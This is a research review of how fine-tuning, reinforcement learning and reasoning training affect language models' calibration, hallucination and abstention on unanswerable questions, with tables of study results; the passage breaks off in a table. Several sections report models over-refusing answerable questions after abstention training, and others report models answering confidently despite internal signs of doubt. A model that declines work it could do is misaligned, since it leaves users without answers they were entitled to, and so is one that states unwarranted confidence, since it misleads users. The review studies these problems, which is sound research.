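Repetition may be one source of overconfidence, as with forecasting questions in reinforcement learning. Each time the model sees the same election, it can lower its loss by moving the winner's probability closer to 100%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid this when the true odds are known. The algorithm draws a new outcome each time a prompt appears, so a question about a fair die would come with many different answers, and memorising one wouldn't help. This wouldn't work for a real election, which has only one outcome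 to train on.

The choice of examples also matters, because questions that all have firm answers aren't representative of what people ask. Some labels also state facts the model has no basis for, so it can only memorise or guess them. The loss applies only to the words in the training answers, so if no answer includes a percentage, training doesn't directly teach the model what confidence to state.

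### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on answers it doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model simple factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", each with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

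The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything, and the unknown facts had done clear damage. A linear formula described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

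test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

For a data set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned only the known facts, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown. On the facts the model had originally known best, it was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

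These results measure accuracy, so a wrong answer that the model assigned a probability of 30% counts the same as one it assigned 99%. They show that the model made more errors, but not that it became overconfident.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. They hypothesized that a model has difficulty learning the correct answer to each unfamiliar question, but can reduce its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess matches how often each label appears in the unfamiliar examples.

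To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 25% for each letter. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

On open trivia, a model trained on the correct answer to every question invented answers more often as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

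A calibrated model should give each of four options a probability of 25% when it has no information about which is correct. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore leave token probabilities calibrated while the text is misleading. Someone who asks an open question sees only one answer, and an invented name looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 5% or 95%.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when doing so scored 0. The first scheme is an accuracy-only reward on a different scale, so it creates the same incentive to guess.

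### Forgetting and guessing

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the errors Gekhman and colleagues found earlier are mainly a form of forgetting. It repeats the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tests the models on other facts they had known well. Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts.

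They tried two main remedies. One updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, and froze the rest of the network. The other, self-distillation, penalised the model when its probabilities drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
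| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | 91% |
| Known facts only | None included | 96% |

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation, and 0.9 when only the attention layers were trained.

To find out why the model forgot, Kaplan and colleagues taught it which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on random codes never cut it by more than 4. The model represents Bergadena and Milan in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can also push its answer for Milan towards Greece.

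Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely behavioural explanation, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it has learned the fact. If that were the cause, random codes should do as much harm as realistic names. But they tested only facts the model had once learned, so their result explains why the model lost those facts, not whether it also became more likely to guess about things it had never learned.

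Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide better evidence on guessing. They split the replies in 3,468 training conversations into separate claims. They then asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. In their main method, Recall Rewrite, another model rewrote the replies without the unknown claims, or replaced a reply with a refusal if too little was left.

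They also varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the numbers of refusals (302) and other replies (1,777) the same. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
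| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model can learn to refuse when it doesn't know the answer if refusals are the only training examples that go beyond its knowledge. Examples that assert facts it doesn't know teach it to answer anyway. The replies with more known claims were also longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

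The more cautious model gave fewer correct facts. Recall Rewrite had a similar drawback on questions about invented concepts. It raised the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 44% to 66%, but the share of refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%.

### Three findings that seem to conflict

Studies of calibration itself seem to reach different conclusions. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on known material causes overconfidence, while training on new knowledge improves calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) found that supervised fine-tuning produces much better calibration than RLVR. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that supervised fine-tuning makes models overconfident.

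| Study | Fine-tuned models | Questions | Measure of confidence | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Mostly multiple-choice | Token probability | More or fewer known examples |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | Multiple-choice and safe/unsafe labels | Token probability of the final answer | The starting model and RLVR |
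| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5, mostly 1.5 billion | Dated facts in a supplied text | Missed abstentions | The starting model and RL |

Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier finding that fine-tuning on unknown facts causes errors, because calibration depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. If fine-tuning on new facts lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% and average confidence from 92% to 78%, the model makes more mistakes but is better calibrated, because the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.

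When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on known science questions, the model's accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they fine-tuned it on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77).

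They suggest that the model quickly overfits to material that matches what it has already learned. Selection may also contribute, because known questions are by definition ones the model can already get right, so its preferred answer is correct unusually often in that training set. Training on that set with log loss favours very high confidence, which is unjustified on a more typical set of questions. Unknown questions have the opposite bias, since the model's preferred answer is initially wrong.

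Removing known examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on one data set and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues had more success with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer slightly below 100%. When they applied it only to known examples, ECE on the science questions fell from 0.112 to 0.025 without loss of accuracy.

Yaldiz and colleagues used a similar measure of confidence but compared supervised fine-tuning with an overconfident starting model. On one set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model began with an ECE of 0.168, which supervised fine-tuning reduced to 0.060 and RLVR to 0.148. Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE in all 12 combinations of model and data set, although RLVR was usually more accurate.

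Training length may explain why they saw less overconfidence than Wang and colleagues. Five passes through 500 examples in batches of 32 is about 80 steps, whereas Llama's confidence exceeded its accuracy after 200. But the two studies may have used different batch sizes, so their step counts may not be strictly comparable.

A more serious problem with the comparison to RLVR is that the RLVR models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, while the supervised models answered immediately. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the token B is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. Yaldiz and colleagues showed this by replacing a model's reasoning with text from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched answers at least 92% of the time and was still almost certain of its answer.

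The RLVR results therefore combine the effects of the reward and of reasoning before answering. ECE was lower after RLVR than before it in all 12 combinations, so the results also don't show that the reward made calibration worse. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to higher accuracy, since nearly all the confidence scores remained close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues use "overconfident" in a different sense. They gave models a text and a question about a particular period, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce. The correct reply was "No Answer". After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained less often on both unanswerable and answerable questions. Abstention rates don't measure the model's probabilities, however, and only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so training on them would favor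 answering. After training, the share of replies to the easier questions that exactly matched the recorded answer also fell, from 8.1% to 1.8%.

Reinforcement learning reduced correct abstentions far more than supervised fine-tuning did on questions unlike those used in training. On SQuAD, a reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions, the starting model correctly abstained on 1,266. It abstained on 1,052 after supervised fine-tuning on the easier dated questions, but on only 11 after reinforcement learning. The reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer but only 1 for a correct abstention, which may have encouraged the model to answer.

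These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. Supervised fine-tuning can improve an overconfident model's calibration, but it can also make a model overconfident if it continues too long, and make it abstain less if most of the examples have answers. Results also vary between otherwise similar runs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, data set and confidence score, and found that calibration varied widely both before and after supervised fine-tuning. One more pass through the data could sharply reduce how well confidence separated good answers from bad ones, and the best confidence score depended on the number of passes. A result from one checkpoint and one measure is therefore weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning in general.

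RLVR doesn't always discourage abstention either. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training. The model refused 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences between replies, and 229 after RLVR.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Commercial chatbots go through instruction tuning, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning with later training on preferences or rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It measured ECE over all four options rather than just the model's chosen answer.

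The base models had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, while the instruction-tuned models, used in their normal chat format, had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the tuned models with the base models' plain prompt to separate the effect of training from that of the format. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1.

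Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after instruction tuning, but it was already poor before. When asked for a percentage, the base models had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 to 0.71 for the tuned models in chat format. The test asked about every option, including the wrong ones, so a model that readily endorsed any answer would score very badly.

The tuned models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Their stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer was in the model's reply than when it was in the user's message. This part of the overconfidence can't come from what the models know about the question, because the question and answer were the same in both cases.

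*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration worsened in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. This suggests that the decline came more from a general change in how the models assign probabilities than from particular facts in the training examples.

Neither comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning caused the harm, since each treats the developer's later training as a whole. In the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, most of the harm came with the later preference training.

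### Labels from after the cutoff

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model specifically on events after its knowledge cutoff, so the effect of such labels can only be inferred. For example, a developer could train a model with a June 2026 cutoff on the question "Who won the French presidential election of 2027?" once the result is known. The model's earlier training data doesn't include the winner, and the polls in that data support only a probability.

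If the model saw thousands of such events once each during training, log loss would reward it for learning how often favourites win, and its token probabilities could become reasonable forecasts. If it saw each event many times, it could memorise the winners instead, and its confidence in them would approach 100%. Supervised fine-tuning seems at least as vulnerable to this memorisation as reinforcement learning, because each label contains the answer.

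Even with a single pass, the model would learn from the labels how to word its answers. Every example would name a winner without expressing doubt, though no one with the model's information could have known the result. Kang and colleagues' findings suggest that the model would answer other unfamiliar questions the same way, and Becker and colleagues' findings suggest that a few hundred refusals elsewhere in the data might not prevent this. A model that gave Le Pen a 45% chance could then write "Marine Le Pen" in 45 of 100 samples and another name in the rest, always as a flat statement.

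Training on such labels might also make the model forget older facts. News from after the cutoff is mostly about people and places already in its training data, and Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting when new names resembled familiar ones. Training the model on who won a 2027 election could therefore interfere with its recall of earlier facts about the candidates.

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on events from just after its training cutoff, with one pass over the data for some copies and many for others, and then ask each copy about later events. They would need to measure both the token probabilities and the wording of the replies, since the probabilities could become better calibrated while the wording became more certain.

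## Does training on answerable questions spread to questions without an answer?

If every question in a model's training has an answer, the model may learn to answer questions that have none. Researchers have mostly tested this on problems with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. They usually count abstentions, which shows whether a model answers when it shouldn't but not whether its probabilities match the odds. Training for reasoning seems to make many models abstain less, especially when information is missing. There is much less evidence of this for questions about the future, which models often correctly decline to answer.

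### How AbstentionBench works

The broadest test is AbstentionBench, which contains 20 data sets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 of the data sets after a systematic search, and made the other three by deleting the background from maths and science problems. They sorted the questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One question with missing context is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated. The data sets also include answerable questions, to detect over-refusal.

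Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses of the 20 models tested, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the benchmark's label for whether a model should abstain and a warning that the label might be wrong. Seeing the label could have made the judge too generous on unanswerable questions. This would affect all the models, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for comparisons between models.

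### Abstention after each stage of training

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models based on Meta's Llama 3.1, released a copy of each model after every stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see at which stage abstention changed. The table gives average abstention recall on the unanswerable questions and average accuracy on the answerable ones.

| Stage | Recall, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion | Recall, 70 billion parameters | Accuracy, 70 billion |
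|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Abstention fell at the RLVR stage, when the models trained on maths and on instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise that a clear-cut reward for correctness interferes with how models handle uncertain questions. But the drop was only two percentage points in the smaller model and one in the larger, and both still abstained more than their base models. In Becker and colleagues' biography test, a different model, OLMo 3 7B, refused slightly more often after RLVR.

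Tülu's training improved abstention overall but reduced it on questions with missing context. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the models received any reward for correctness. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. The data also included training examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated Tülu's scores on other questions.

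### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Abstention fell much further in two models fine-tuned to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from it | 80% | 43% |

The drops of 20 and 28 points average to the 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so the later fine-tuning probably caused the drops.

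This is an indirect test of an accuracy-only reward, though. Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a larger model trained with rewards for correct answers. They may have picked up its tendency to always reach an answer, or their training examples may have included too few abstentions. The test procedure also cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and prompted s1.1 with "Final Answer", which may have made it less likely to say that there wasn't one.

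Longer reasoning did little to improve abstention. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. On science questions with missing context, OpenAI's o1 had an abstention recall of 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Averaged over the whole benchmark, o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so a reasoning model isn't necessarily much worse at abstaining than an ordinary one.

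The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. One benchmark problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, with the ladder's length deleted. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing, but then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 metres per second. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision, because the models also wrote doubts about questions they could answer.

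### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Models were best at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows. Several had near-perfect recall on Known Unknowns, a small set that includes future events and unsolved problems. Kirichenko and colleagues describe such questions as the exception to their finding that leading models struggle to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 79% of questions with unknown answers, compared with 53% of those with false premises.

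The benchmark also includes the "Future unknown" questions from KUQ. One is which country would host the 2050 Olympics, and Qwen2.5 32B correctly replied that nobody had decided yet. The published tables report only combined scores for these and other questions whose answers are unknown, including unsolved problems and requests a text model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file. The reasoning models' average drop of 24 points therefore can't be read as a drop on questions about future events.

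The results are less reassuring for questions about recent events. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. If an answer had changed between them, they counted the question as unanswerable for models whose training data ended earlier. More accurate models tended to abstain less on this set, perhaps because a better-informed model is more likely to have a plausible but outdated answer.

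This is only a correlation between models from different developers, so it doesn't show that training for accuracy caused the difference. The scoring also requires a model to abstain on questions whose answers changed after its cutoff and answer the rest, but a model has no information about which answers changed. A sensible warning that all its information may be out of date will therefore sometimes count as over-abstention. Recall alone can be very high, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 95% of the questions in the wider group about outdated information.

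### Retests on newer models

The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones persisted in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench. QuestBench's unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

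Despite this warning, all the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. Part of it could come from better answers to the answerable questions, which would also widen the gap between answering and abstaining.

Eighty-three people were also tested on a small selection of the questions. They were better than every reasoning model at recognising unanswerable questions, although they too did better on the answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. On unanswerable questions, the models first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, but usually kept reasoning long after that.

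In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that detected missing information went on to abstain. They counted a model as having detected the gap when another model judged that its reasoning mentioned the missing information.

| Model | Detected missing information | Abstained | Abstained after detecting it |
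|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |

Both models failed to detect the missing information in about half the cases. When they did detect it, they still answered about 60% of the time. The questions came mostly from maths, science and medicine, where the text usually looks like an ordinary problem and has no future date as a clue.

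### Signals of doubt inside the model

A model's internal activity can also indicate that a problem is unsolvable when its answer doesn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems altered to make them unsolvable, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time, even though the prompt invited them to write "I don't know". In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

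To look for a hidden signal, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. When tested on other problems, the probes became more accurate as the model's reasoning progressed, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had been stuck in endless reasoning, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. It was less confident in "I don't know" than when it abstained unprompted, which may explain why it normally kept reasoning.

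A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It might also detect clumsy wording left by the alterations rather than unsolvability itself. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) offers stronger evidence. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model abstain, so the signal can affect what the model writes.

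*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that recognising an unanswerable question and judging whether an answer is correct need different internal signals in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The result also held for real users' questions with false premises. A developer who improves a model's confidence in its answers may therefore still need to teach it to spot questions it shouldn't answer.

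Forecasts of real events show a similar gap between internal signals and stated confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict events. Its stated confidence was too high, while probes trained on its activations were much better calibrated. The same was true of two GLM models that had no additional training. Some of the probes' advantage may come from fitting them to known outcomes, which can correct a consistent bias even without finding better information. None of the models had been trained only on answerable facts, so the study doesn't show where their overconfidence came from.

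### When caution spreads

Training on answerable questions can also make a model more willing to abstain, if abstaining can earn a reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a base version of Qwen3-4B on maths problems that all had answers. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned a value between 0 and 0.8. Each prompt included a sentence about how cautious to be, matched to the reward for abstaining. The training method included a change to stop the model from abstaining every time.

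On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention was 0.472 with the least cautious prompt tested and 0.677 with the most cautious, compared with 0.590 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. So a model can learn from hard maths problems to abstain on questions about history or medicine, without seeing any unanswerable examples.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable. A model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 if all the questions were pooled, although Arora and colleagues averaged the scores of separate data sets. They also left out the prompt under which abstaining had earned nothing in training, which would have shown what happened under the equivalent of an accuracy-only reward. Measuring refusals before and after ordinary maths training tests that reward more directly.

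### From known facts to future probabilities

No published study appears to have trained a model only on known facts and then scored its probabilities for future events. The closest experiments test calibration on other questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.84 on SimpleQA for a model trained on maths with an accuracy-only reward. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 14.7 points in one case. The second result shows that fine-tuning on one task can harm calibration on another.

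The evidence that calibration transfers between forecasts and facts comes from Chandak and colleagues, who trained their model on forecasts and then tested it on facts, the reverse of the case considered here.

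## How much does mixing unanswerable questions into training help?

A developer can teach a model to admit ignorance by adding training questions whose correct answer is "I don't know." Even a fairly small share of these questions can restore many of the refusals that an accuracy-only reward removes. But the model also starts declining questions it could have answered, and it doesn't learn to give odds on questions it can't answer.

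### Making maths problems impossible

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition maths problems with known answers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unsolvable, choosing among five methods or leaving a problem alone if none suited it.

| Method | Original problem | Rewritten problem |
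|---|---|---|
| Remove key information | Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5 km race, doubling for each further kilometre | The length of the race is missing |
| Make key information vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles | She has more than 20 |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something unrelated | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? (The problem doesn't mention Johnson) |
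| Remove the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | "How?" |

Shi and colleagues instructed o3-mini to avoid giveaways such as "unspecified" or "unknown". They named the resulting data set Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They added an instruction to every question, solvable or not, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

The SUM reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 1 for "I don't know" to an impossible one, and 0 for anything else. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues, introduced the formula to define honesty about the model's own knowledge. In that paper, a model should decline any question it can't answer correctly, whereas in SUM, "I don't know" gets a reward of 0 on any solvable problem, even one far too hard for the model.

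Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They repeated the training, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the problems with impossible versions.

### Refusals before and after ordinary training

The runs with no impossible problems test an accuracy-only reward fairly directly. The prompt invited the model to answer "I don't know", but that answer never received any reward.

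Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions: human-labelled maths word problems from UMWP, 1,032 questions from SelfAware, and 246 human-checked problems from SUM. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The largest falls were more than 80%. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax".

### Adding 10% impossible problems

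The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were impossible. The first three rows show the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined, and the other five show accuracy on solvable maths problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (refusals) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
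| SelfAware (refusals) | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| SUM (refusals) | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MATH-500 (accuracy) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench (accuracy) | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva (accuracy) | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
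| AMC 2023 (accuracy) | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The three larger models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, including those in SelfAware, which are mostly not about maths. The 1.5-billion-parameter maths model hardly changed on the maths sets and still answered about two thirds of the SelfAware questions.

Average accuracy on the five maths tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in each model. The largest drop on a single test was 10 points on AMC 2023, a difference of four questions because that test has only 40.

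The SelfAware result suggests that the effect extends to questions about the future, which make up about 15% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. After training only on maths, Qwen2.5-7B answered just 6% of the unanswerable questions. Even if every question it answered was about the future, it would still have declined about 60% of the questions of that kind.

### Why the share matters

Unanswerable questions made almost no difference when they were 1% of the training data. Qwen2.5-7B declined about 80% of the unanswerable questions when the share was 10%, and about 95% when it was 30%. The small maths model went from declining about 15% to 90%, with no clear loss of accuracy. The share needed seems to vary considerably between models.

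Accuracy on solvable problems fell more when 50% of the training questions were unanswerable. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every share of unanswerable questions. These figures are approximate readings from training curves.

The reward rule helps explain the pattern. Suppose a model gives a problem a probability *u* of being impossible, and would solve it with probability *p* if it were solvable:

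average reward for answering = (1 − *u*) × *p*

average reward for "I don't know" = *u*

The model does better by declining whenever *p* is less than *u*/(1 − *u*). If it can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, *u* is the share of impossible problems in the mixture. When that share is 1%, the model should decline if its chance of solving a problem is below 1%. The threshold rises to 11% at a share of 10% and to 43% at a share of 30%. At a share of 50%, the model would do best by declining everything.

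Real models don't go that far, because they can partly tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. But a larger share of unanswerable problems in training still makes them more likely to decline hard problems that have answers. The threshold for declining also comes from the composition of the training data, which is unrelated to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What the refusal rates leave out

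Some of the "impossible" problems were faulty. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be sound, so training sometimes rewarded "I don't know" for the wrong reason. The problems were hard to judge even for experts, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The faulty problems matter more for the training data than for the SUM test, which used only checked problems.

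The instruction to say "I don't know" may also explain much of the improvement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a model with a similar instruction in half the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Someone asking who will win an election is unlikely to add such an instruction, but a developer could put it in the system prompt, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

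The biggest gap in the evidence is whether this training makes models refuse factual questions they could answer. Shi and colleagues' answerable test questions were all maths, and they used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, on which a model that always declined would score 100%.

Wang and colleagues tested models on factual questions after training them on a mixture of SUM's impossible maths problems, solvable maths, trivia and longer questions. In the version they preferred, Qwen3-4B's correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 34% to 45%, while its wrong answers fell from 66% to 29%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Because the training included trivia and the model could earn a reward of 0.1 for declining to answer, the improvement can't be attributed to the impossible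 maths problems alone.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the clearest measure of over-refusal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on SUM data with about 30% unanswerable problems. On those problems, the model earned a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. They also tested a penalty for declining answerable questions, which the original SUM rule lacks. Their test covers medicine, reading comprehension and world knowledge as well as maths.

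| Training | Answerable questions: correct | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
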